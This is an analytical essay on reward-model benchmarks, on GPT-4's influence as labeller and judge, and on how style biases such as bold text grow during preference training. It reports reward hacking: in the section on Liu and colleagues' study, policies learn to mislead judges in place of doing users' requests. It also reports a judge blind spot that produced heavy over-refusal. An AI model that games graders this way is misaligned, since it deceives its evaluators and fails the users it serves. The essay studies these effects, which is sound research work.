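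The Neighbor subset best distinguishes between the explanations. Its wrong answers also respond to a different question, but that question comes from an existing dataset instead of GPT-4. If OffsetBias had given Skywork's model a general advantage at spotting off-topic answers, the model should have led on Neighbor too, but it did not.

The advantage may be specific to the way GPT-4 alters questions. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often swaps a phrase for a related one, so its altered questions are less varied than those in Neighbor. The OffsetBias pairs probably share this pattern, since GPT-4 altered their questions in the same way. Alternatively, Nvidia's larger model may already have been able to detect most off-topic answers, and OffsetBias only helped Skywork's model catch up. That would explain why the two models tie on Neighbor, but not why Skywork's leads on GPTInst.

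The tie on Neighbor also fits Nvidia's explanation, under which a gap should appear only where GPT-4 supplied the ground truth. The tie is therefore evidence against a broad version of the rival explanation, but it doesn't support the claim that Skywork's model learned GPT-4's preferences. Familiarity with GPT-4's writing would be enough to produce an advantage on questions that GPT-4 altered.

### Other evidence from the training data

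The most direct test would be to retrain Skywork's model without OffsetBias and compare the subset scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not publish that comparison, but they trained the same Gemma model on two other datasets. One was Preference 700K, an earlier collection without OffsetBias, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. The other was an unfiltered version of Skywork's own data with about 378,000 pairs, about 2% of them from OffsetBias.

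The model scored 71.7 on Chat Hard when trained on Preference 700K, 87.5 with the unfiltered data and 91.4 with the final selection. Scores rose with the share of OffsetBias in the data but not with the number of labels from GPT models, though the datasets differed in many other ways.

Some reward models trained on GPT-4's verdicts did worse than guessing on GPTInst. Lambert and colleagues report an accuracy of 25.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, a chatbot trained on UltraFeedback, and 23.9% for Starling-RM-7B, trained on Nectar. Both models usually picked the answer to the wrong question, perhaps because a dataset that rewards polish teaches a model the opposite of what GPTInst tests. Reward models trained on human labels can also score poorly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF and two other human-labelled datasets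 scored no higher than 60% on Chat Hard.

GPT-4's preferences could also have reached Skywork's model through ArmoRM, a route Nvidia does not mention. ArmoRM, which strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' tests, labelled 59,539 (73%) of Skywork's training pairs. It had itself been trained on several datasets, including UltraFeedback, so its labels could reflect some of GPT-4's preferences. However, ArmoRM scored only 77.2% on GPTInst and 66.0% on GPTOut, so copying it would not explain Skywork's results on those two sets. On MT-Bench Hard, both models scored 86.5%.

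### How much MT-Bench Hard can show

MT-Bench Hard is the only one of the six subsets whose labels are based on GPT-4's grades. GPT-4 gave the chosen answers a 7 or 8 out of 10 and the rejected answers a 5 or 6. Lambert and colleagues say that people checked RewardBench's pairs, but GPT-4's grades determined which answer the checkers were shown as the proposed winner. MT-Bench Hard is therefore the right subset to check for the effect that Nvidia suggested, but it has only 37 pairs. Nvidia's model got 28 right and Skywork's got 32.

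If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.757 \times 0.243}{37} + \frac{0.865 \times 0.135}{37}} \approx 0.090$$

The gap of 0.108 is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time.

Both models judged the same pairs, so their scores are not really independent, and a paired test can be more sensitive. The evidence for Nvidia's explanation would be strongest if Skywork's model got everything right that Nvidia's did, plus four more pairs. Even then, if each of those four pairs were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

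Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gaps on the other two subsets in the group. The same formula gives a gap of 2.8 standard errors for GPTInst and 2.5 for GPTOut. Skywork's model is probably better on these kinds of pairs, but the labels on those pairs did not come from GPT-4's preferences.

Other models' scores on MT-Bench Hard don't settle whether learning from GPT-4 helps a model predict its grades. Starling-RM-34B, which trained only on GPT-4's rankings in Nectar, scored 91.9%, higher than Skywork's model, as one would expect if it does help. But an older OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa got all 37 MT-Bench Hard pairs right and all 47 GPTOut pairs wrong. It may simply have given higher scores to answers that looked more thorough. Three later versions of GPT-4 that Lambert and colleagues tested as judges scored between 78.4% and 86.5%, so even they did not fully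 reproduce GPT-4's original grades.

### Overlapping prompts

A benchmark and a training set can also share prompts. Nathan Lambert, who leads RewardBench, found such an overlap in the first release of Skywork's data and published the counts in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He looked for prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts were generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that Llama reproduced them.

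The search found matches for 673 of RewardBench's nearly 3,000 prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming. Only 41 were in Chat Hard: 12 in GPTInst, 12 in Neighbor, 2 in GPTOut and 5 in each of the other subsets. The 2 matches in GPTOut are too few to explain a nine-pair lead there. The 12 in GPTInst could in principle explain the ten-pair lead on that subset, but Neighbor also had 12 and the models almost tied on it.

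Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the overlapping Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both of their models. The Gemma model's overall score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Its Chat Hard score fell from 91.4 to 89.9, but was still 4.2 points ahead of Nvidia's. The smaller Llama model improved on both. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Preference 700K had matches for even more RewardBench prompts (800), but training on it led to much lower Chat Hard scores. Overlapping prompts are therefore unlikely to explain much of Skywork's lead.

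A reward model can overfit a benchmark even when its training data contains none of the benchmark's exact examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues further filtered and added to their data, then trained a version of the Gemma model that scored 96.8 on RewardBench. They held it back for more testing, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting.

### Benchmarks with other ground truths

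If Skywork's lead on Chat Hard reflected better general judgement, it should also appear on a benchmark whose pairs come from a different source. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a reward model gains little by recognising the writer. The wrong answer contains a factual error, a wrong result or a similar flaw. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. In the hard part, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

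Nvidia's model scores 70.7% overall on RM-Bench and Skywork's scores 70.5%. On the hard part, Nvidia's scores 48.0% and Skywork's 50.0%, about what guessing would yield. If GPT-4 had made Skywork's model favour elaborate answers much more than Nvidia's does, Skywork's should have done worse on the hard part, but it did slightly better. The scores also show that human labels did not prevent style from outweighing correctness in Nvidia's model.

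Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has one part based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena and another based on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A reward model that has learned what people like but isn't good at spotting errors can do well on the first part, but would do worse on the second.

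Most reward-model benchmarks reuse prompts from chatbot tests, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts from people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, the benchmark has 1,824 items and is not yet saturated, meaning that it can still separate good models. New prompts reduce the risk of overlap with training data, but language models still help decide which answers are correct in some parts of the benchmark, including factuality.

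These benchmarks can rank models very differently. In his post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, first author of the Nvidia paper, cites a correlation of only 0.03 between scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human-vote part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. He treats this as a reason for suspicion when a model leads on both, as an experimental 8-billion-parameter version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* did. That version was trained on all 40 million of Skywork's newer preference pairs.

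Skywork had not released those pairs, so Wang tested for overfitting indirectly. He used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels are based on correctness. The questions include an instruction for the chatbot to repeat its chosen letter five times, for example as "KKKKK". Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is right. The experimental model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, or 21 fewer questions judged correctly. Four other Skywork models of similar size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points.

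Wang concludes that the experimental model had overfitted to the format of these questions, though he does not claim to know how. The test is simple and he works for a competitor, but anyone with the public models can repeat it. The test also shows that a benchmark with objective labels can still be unreliable, because a model can learn irrelevant features of the questions. Wang therefore recommends keeping some benchmark data private.

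### Questions to ask of a benchmark

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by recognising a writer's style if different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, so it helps to check who wrote them before relying on the score. In 100 of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected one. Most reward models score above 90% on these pairs, but two small Qwen chatbots, used as reward models, scored 8% and 9%. A model that simply failed to recognise quality would score about 50%, so these two must have responded consistently to some other difference between the writers, perhaps length. A reward model with the opposite preference could score above 90% without judging quality any better.

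The meaning of a score also depends on how the winning answer in each pair was chosen. On MT-Bench Hard, GPT-4's grades determined the winner, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4. On GPTInst, the winner is the answer that addresses the question asked, so a high score is evidence that the reward model can recognise such answers, even though GPT-4 helped write the pairs. Nvidia's table puts both subsets under the same heading.

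Finally, it matters who checked the labels and whether they already knew the proposed winner. A reviewer who sees that GPT-4 gave one answer an 8 and the other a 6 may agree without much thought. LLMBar had a stronger check, because two authors labelled part of it independently. MT-Bench Hard has only 37 pairs, so a few people could relabel it in a day without seeing GPT-4's grades. If Skywork's lead disappeared under the new labels, Nvidia's explanation would be more plausible, at least for that subset.

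## Training a chatbot on the reward model and scoring it with the labeller

A reward model's preference for bold text affects a chatbot only when a developer uses the scores to train the chatbot or to choose among its answers. Training repeatedly favours higher-scoring answers, so a modest bonus for bold text can lead a chatbot that used it occasionally to use it habitually. If the labeller then judges the finished chatbot, the bold text can also raise the chatbot's benchmark score.

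### How a small bonus grows

When training includes the usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is the one from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose bold text adds *b* to the reward, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. Adding up the probabilities of all the bold answers and all the plain ones gives

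$$\frac{P^*(\text{bold})}{P^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{bold})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain})} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of bold text by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about biases that a reward model learns from human annotators.

GPT-4 Turbo's choices between answers with the same content gave a bonus of about 2.14. At a β of 1, that multiplies the odds by 8.5. If 20% of the starting model's answers have bold text, the odds are 0.25, and training raises them to 2.1, or a share of 68%. Halving β squares the multiplier and raises the share to 95%:

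| β | Answers with bold text | Comparisons won against the starting model, with the labeller as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 59% |
| 1 | 68% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the answers' content has not improved, so a reader who doesn't care about bold text would prefer the trained policy 50% of the time in every row. These figures describe the best possible policy for each β, and real training usually stops well short of it.

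If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, a β of 1 makes the policy write each one as often as the labeller would pick it. A smaller β exaggerates the labeller's preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which a β of 0.1 raises an answer's probability from above 70% under the reward model to above 99% under the policy. The paper calls this preference collapse.

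Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 in one study may therefore change a policy less than a β of 1 in another.

Some training methods also rescale the rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues used, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers are equally good but two have bold text, those two get about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, whether the bonus for bold was 2 or 0.02. A slight preference then has as much influence as a strong one. Liu and colleagues, like the developers of Olmo 3, also left out the penalty, so nothing in the training goal would keep the share of bold text below 100%.

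The formula for the odds assumes that bold and plain answers are otherwise equally good. Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition for biases such as sycophancy. Under weak optimisation, a feature spreads if answers with it have a higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average, so the feature can become rarer even if its average reward is higher.

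Suppose every bold answer scores 1, 99% of plain answers score 0, and the remaining 1% of plain answers are outstanding and score 3. If 20% of answers are bold before training, the share after training is 36% at a β of 1, 27% at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.25. Stronger optimisation (a lower β) therefore doesn't always favour style, but it can when formatting is an easier way to gain reward than better content.

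### Formatting after training

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured an extreme case. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers that had different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings it wrote for new prompts:

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three sections | 4.4 |
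| DPO, preferring three sections to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring two sections to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, with three sections in both answers | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards three sections. Training it to prefer three sections to two moved it far beyond any answer in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers and includes no target for the number of headings. The last row suggests that DPO does not add headings without such a difference. This was a worst case, because the chosen answer in every pair had more headings, whereas with ordinary labels it would sometimes have fewer.

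Zhang and colleagues tested a more typical process with the reward models they had trained on UltraFeedback. The baseline model, trained without any pairs containing bold text or lists, had only a slight preference for bold text and almost none for lists. They had added pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both to the training data for three other models.

They first used these reward models to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already formatted many of its answers. It wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. All four resulting policies, including the one trained with the baseline reward model, used bold text and lists more often than the original model. The reward models trained to favour a feature generally produced larger increases than the baseline.

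Deleting the formatted pairs therefore did not prevent amplification. The baseline reward model's slight preference for bold text may have affected which of five answers it ranked first or last. The formatted answers may also have been more thorough, in which case the reward model could have picked them for their content.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three policies from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. They used the reward model with both added biases, which picked bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. They trained the first policy with DPO on a single batch of answers. The second went through three rounds of DPO, writing new answers for each. They trained the third with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the reward model scores the policy's answers throughout training.

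| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 |

One batch of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by 12, PPO by 79 and three rounds of DPO by 99. The results probably differed partly because so few of the starting model's answers had bold text. If those answers were spread evenly, fewer than 2% of prompts would have had one among their five answers, so the reward model had few chances to favour bold text in a single batch. In later rounds, the policy used bold text more often, so the reward model could favour it more often. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference model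 after each round, so the penalty applied only to changes since the previous round.

In the table, three rounds of DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval score but raised the MATH score by less than a point. PPO almost tripled the AlpacaEval score even though its GSM8K score fell. These results show how misleading a chat score could be, but not how much of the gain came from formatting. Chat answers can improve without better mathematics, and there is no matching policy trained with an unbiased reward model for comparison.

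A comparison of two other teams' models suggests that bold text was not the main cause. Both were trained from the same starting model. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and scored 31.3 on AlpacaEval, while the other used it in 7.9% and scored 33.4.

Best-of-*n* sampling can also exploit a reward model, without training the chatbot. The chatbot writes *n* answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 8B Instruct with the reward model that favoured both bold text and lists. As *n* increased, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

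These increases are modest. If each answer had an independent 42.8% chance of containing bold text, and a bold answer was always picked when one was available, 67% of the chosen answers would contain bold text with only two to choose from. Evidently, the choice depended on more than formatting, or answers to the same prompt tended to have similar formatting.

### Early chatbots trained and judged by GPT-4

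Starling, a Berkeley chatbot from November 2023, is an early example of GPT-4 serving as both labeller and judge. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe training Openchat 3.5, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings in Nectar. The chatbot's MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%, both with GPT-4 as judge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with fixed answers, fell from 64.3 to 63.9.

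Starling scored just above Claude 2 on MT-Bench, where Claude 2 got 8.06, but well below it on MMLU, where Claude 2 got 78.5. These results show that a model didn't need more knowledge to get a higher grade from GPT-4. They don't prove that GPT-4 overrated Starling, because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. The AlpacaEval result also predates that benchmark's correction for length.

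In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Starling's developers write that training mainly improves the style of answers, particularly their helpfulness and safety. They claim success only where "the gold reward model is GPT-4's preferences". They warn that human raters might have different preferences from GPT-4, and suggest adding human data to bring the model closer to what people want.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on GPT-4's labels was the best way to get a high score from GPT-4. The study trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on prompts from ShareGPT. The labeller was always also the judge and had the same instructions in both roles, which should have given training on labels an advantage.

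They compared three approaches:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then training with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

For most base models, adding GPT-4's labels after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the AlpacaEval win rate substantially, by more than 10 percentage points in some cases. But imitating GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. Adding GPT-4's labels after imitating its answers brought little or no further gain. The results were similar with Claude as both labeller and judge.

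Much of the apparent benefit of GPT-4's labels therefore came from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers. GPT-4's preferences may still have had an effect. A model that imitates GPT-4 copies its style along with its content, so the comparison is between two ways of learning what GPT-4 favours. No people judged the policies.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simple simulation to explain why imitation can do better. A "student" chooses among 100 possible actions. Its choices centre on the 40th percentile of quality, while a teacher's centre on the 80th. Training the student on preference labels for pairs of its own actions improves it, but less than imitating the teacher does. The labels are accurate, but the student almost never tries the best actions, so the labeller has few chances to favour them. Lowering β would let the student change more, but it would also make errors in the learned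 reward easier to exploit.

The base model also made a large difference. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on labels for its own answers and 68.5% after training on labels for Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B won 45.0% with labels for its own answers and 47.6% with labels for Mistral's. Mistral stayed more than 20 points ahead with the same labeller and judge, so the judge's scores must have depended on something besides how well the training labels matched its preferences.

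### The labeller as a known target

The clearest test of using one model as both labeller and judge comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the standard, so throughout training they could compare the reward from a smaller judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b with the grade from gpt-oss-120b itself.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict gpt-oss-120b's score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce its written reasoning and score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge served as the reward model for three policies, which trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that were not in the judges' training data.

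Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b varied far more. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
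| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on its scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on its scores | 86.0 | Low |

With non-reasoning judges, the policies' training reward kept rising while their grades from the labeller, gpt-oss-120b, fell. This is reward hacking in the usual sense, because the policies had learned to exploit errors in the judges that the labeller did not share. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for diverging from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried with the largest non-reasoning judge.

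Agreement on existing answers predicted these outcomes poorly. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet training on one led to high grades and training on the other led to low ones. This is a serious limitation of reward-model benchmarks, which also use existing answers, because a policy can learn during training to write answers that no benchmark includes.

Reasoning alone was not enough either. Grades still fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, though less severely. An 8B judge trained on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, also led to more reward hacking.

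Liu and colleagues examined more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found that it had learned a consistent way to get high grades by misleading the judges instead of carrying out the users' requests. The judging instructions already prohibited such outputs, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect them after several revisions to the instructions.

The outputs also received inflated scores from a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, even though the policy was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. But the first policy scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, and policies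 based on two Qwen models did not reach the same level.

The success with GPT-4.1 is notable because Arena-Hard uses different prompts and compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses because of similar training. Liu and colleagues did not use Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because they considered GPT-4.1's results more stable, so it is unclear whether the same outputs would have misled a judge from another developer.

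This study is better evidence about the danger of relying on a single grader than about ordinary style preferences, because the policies did much more than add bullet points. The results still show that a labeller can give very high grades to answers most users would reject, even when its own labels supplied the training signal.

### A labelling preference that lowered a score

A labeller's preference can also reduce a policy's score if the benchmark corrects for that preference. Geng and colleagues found a possible example while testing whether preference training needs a strong labeller. They trained Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. In one dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model's answer was always chosen over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. In the other, GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

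GPT-4o agreed with the model-size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The two policies had similar average scores across 11 benchmarks, 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. The main exception was length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored lower and gave answers about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o favoured longer answers, which made the policy more verbose and lowered its length-controlled score.

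The explanation is plausible, but the size rule itself tended to favour shorter answers. Its chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself. Some of the 200-character difference may therefore come from the size rule rather than from a preference for length in GPT-4o. Comparing both policies' answers with those from before preference training would help to separate the two effects.

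The policy trained with the size rule scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, up from 12.2 before preference training. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o labelled, gave a score of 32.8. A policy can therefore score highly with a GPT-4 judge without training on any GPT model's preference labels. But the starting model may already have learned some of GPT-4o's style, because its earlier training included GPT-4o's answers.

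### When learning the labeller's preferences raises its grade

A reward model's score for an answer can be treated as the labeller's score plus an error. Training raises the total, but only gains in the first part raise the labeller's grade. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary answers, and the errors are unrelated to the labeller's scores. An answer that the reward model scores 1 point above average will then be about 0.81 points above average on the labeller's score. At this stage, training on the reward model should raise the grade considerably.

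That relationship may not last, because training changes which answers the policy writes. If the policy finds answers that the reward model greatly overrates, the reward can keep rising while the labeller's grade falls, as happened with the non-reasoning judges. Judges that had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably shared more of its errors, so the labeller also overrated answers that exploited the judge. That would explain why the grades kept rising, although Liu and colleagues did not directly measure the overlap in errors.

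The grade also has less room to rise if the policy's answers already have the features that the labeller prefers. With a bonus of 2.14 and a β of 1, training would raise a 20% share of bold answers to 68%, but a 95% share to only 99.4%. The policy must also be able to produce better answers before a labeller can favour them, as the simulation by Sharma and colleagues illustrates. And if the benchmark corrects for a feature such as length, producing more of it may not raise the grade.

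A developer can detect some of these problems by having the labeller grade a sample of the policy's answers every hundred steps or so. Falling grades would show that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the reward model. This check would have missed the problem with Liu and colleagues' most successful policies, whose grades from gpt-oss-120b rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A developer would have found that problem by reading a few dozen of the answers.

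## Testing whether a judge favours models trained on its own labels

When a labeller gives a high grade to a policy trained on its labels, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned the labeller's style preferences. A developer can distinguish between these possibilities by training a second policy on another model's labels and having both labellers judge both policies.

### A crossed test with two labellers

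The developer starts with one base model and one set of answer pairs. Models A and B each label every pair. The developer trains one policy on A's labels and one on B's, with the same method and settings, and has both policies answer the same new questions. A, B and a panel of people then compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

Suppose A prefers the A-trained policy's answers in 58% of comparisons and B prefers them in 50%. The mean, 54%, estimates how good the A-trained policy is relative to the other policy. The 8-point gap between the judges measures favouritism. A difference in quality that both judges detect would raise both figures and leave the gap unchanged.

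These two figures don't show how much of the favouritism comes from each judge. Let *q* be the percentage that an unbiased judge would give the A-trained policy, and let *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> be the points that each judge adds for the policy trained on its own labels:

$$q + f_A = 58, \qquad q - f_B = 50$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a total favouritism of 8 points. The mean equals *q* only if the two judges are equally biased. The human panel can supply the missing value:

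| People prefer the A-trained policy | A's favouritism | B's favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 8 points | 0 points |
| 46% | 12 points | −4 points |

In the last row, B also overrates the A-trained policy. This could happen if both models favour bold text but A favours it more. The A-trained policy would then use more bold text, and both judges would reward it. If A and B favoured bold text equally, both policies would learn to use it equally often and the gap would be zero. Both judges would still overrate the two policies compared with a plainer chatbot, and only human ratings could reveal this.

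A gap can also come from a difference in skill. If A is better at mathematics than B, a policy trained on A's labels may give more correct answers, and B may fail to detect the improvement. Testing the policy on problems with checkable answers would then show that A's higher figure was the accurate one.

Questions with checkable answers also expose errors that two judges share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges' verdicts as rewards to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or decline. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts refused 98% of new questions of that kind, although its overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. Checking against an answer key would catch these refusals, even though another judge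 with the same blind spot would probably approve of them.

The gap between the two judges' win rates could also be due to chance. On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two judges' verdicts were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a gap of 8 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. A second run on the same labels could produce a somewhat different policy, so the developer should train each policy several times.

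Changing only the labeller leaves the cause of a score difference unclear. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares policies trained with different labelling models. With Llama 3.1 70B as labeller instead of GPT-4o, the raw win rate was almost the same (47.5% against 48.3%), but the length-controlled win rate was 5.2 points lower. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's labels may be more accurate, or that the judge may prefer answers that resemble GPT-4o's. Adding a second judge from another developer would help to decide between these explanations.

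### The preference leakage score

Preference leakage is a judge's inflated score for a model trained on data from the same or a related model. Li and colleagues measure it with a crossed design like the one above. They call the trained models students. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, the score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right]$$

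$$AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

Each fraction is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. In the example, A gives its own student 58% and the average is 54%, so the excess is 7.4%. For B's student, B gives 50% and A gives 42%, so the average is 46% and the excess is 8.7%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, about 8%.

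The score is close to the gap in this example because the policies are almost evenly matched. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{g}{4m(1-m)}$$

where *g* is the gap between the judges and *m* is the average win rate of either student. With a gap of 8 points, the score is 8% if the students are equally good, 12.5% if one wins 80% of comparisons on average, and 22% if one wins 90%. A higher score can therefore mean that the students are less evenly matched, even if the judges are no more biased.

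Ties can raise the score too. Suppose 20% of comparisons are ties, and each judge prefers its own student in 44% and the other student in 36%. The gap is still 8 points, but each average is now 40%, so the score is 10%. Arena-Hard's judge can declare ties and AlpacaEval's can't, which may be part of why Li and colleagues usually found higher scores on Arena-Hard.

### Students that imitate a judge's answers

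In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested imitation rather than labelling. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used versions of these models that had not been through instruction training, because that training could already have included another model's outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against one another:

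| Student | Models that supplied data and judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
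| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The 18.4% for Mistral on AlpacaEval comes from a large disagreement between the judges. GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. A developer's conclusion about which student was better would therefore depend on which of the two models was the judge.

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither model favours its own student much, or that the two have similar tastes and favour both students. To investigate, the researchers asked three people to compare answers to 100 questions. Measured against these people's verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least. A win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so this check is too small to rule out shared tastes between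 GPT-4o and Llama.

The main results are fairly robust. In three repetitions with Mistral, the scores varied by about a point. When the Arena-Hard questions were resampled, every pair that included Gemini scored significantly above zero. However, the score listed in that test for Llama and Gemini with Mistral (7.4%) doesn't match the 13.1% in the main results. The size of the effect is less certain, because rewording the judging prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

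The judge does not have to be the model that wrote the training answers. Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the two, using Mistral students and models from OpenAI and Google:

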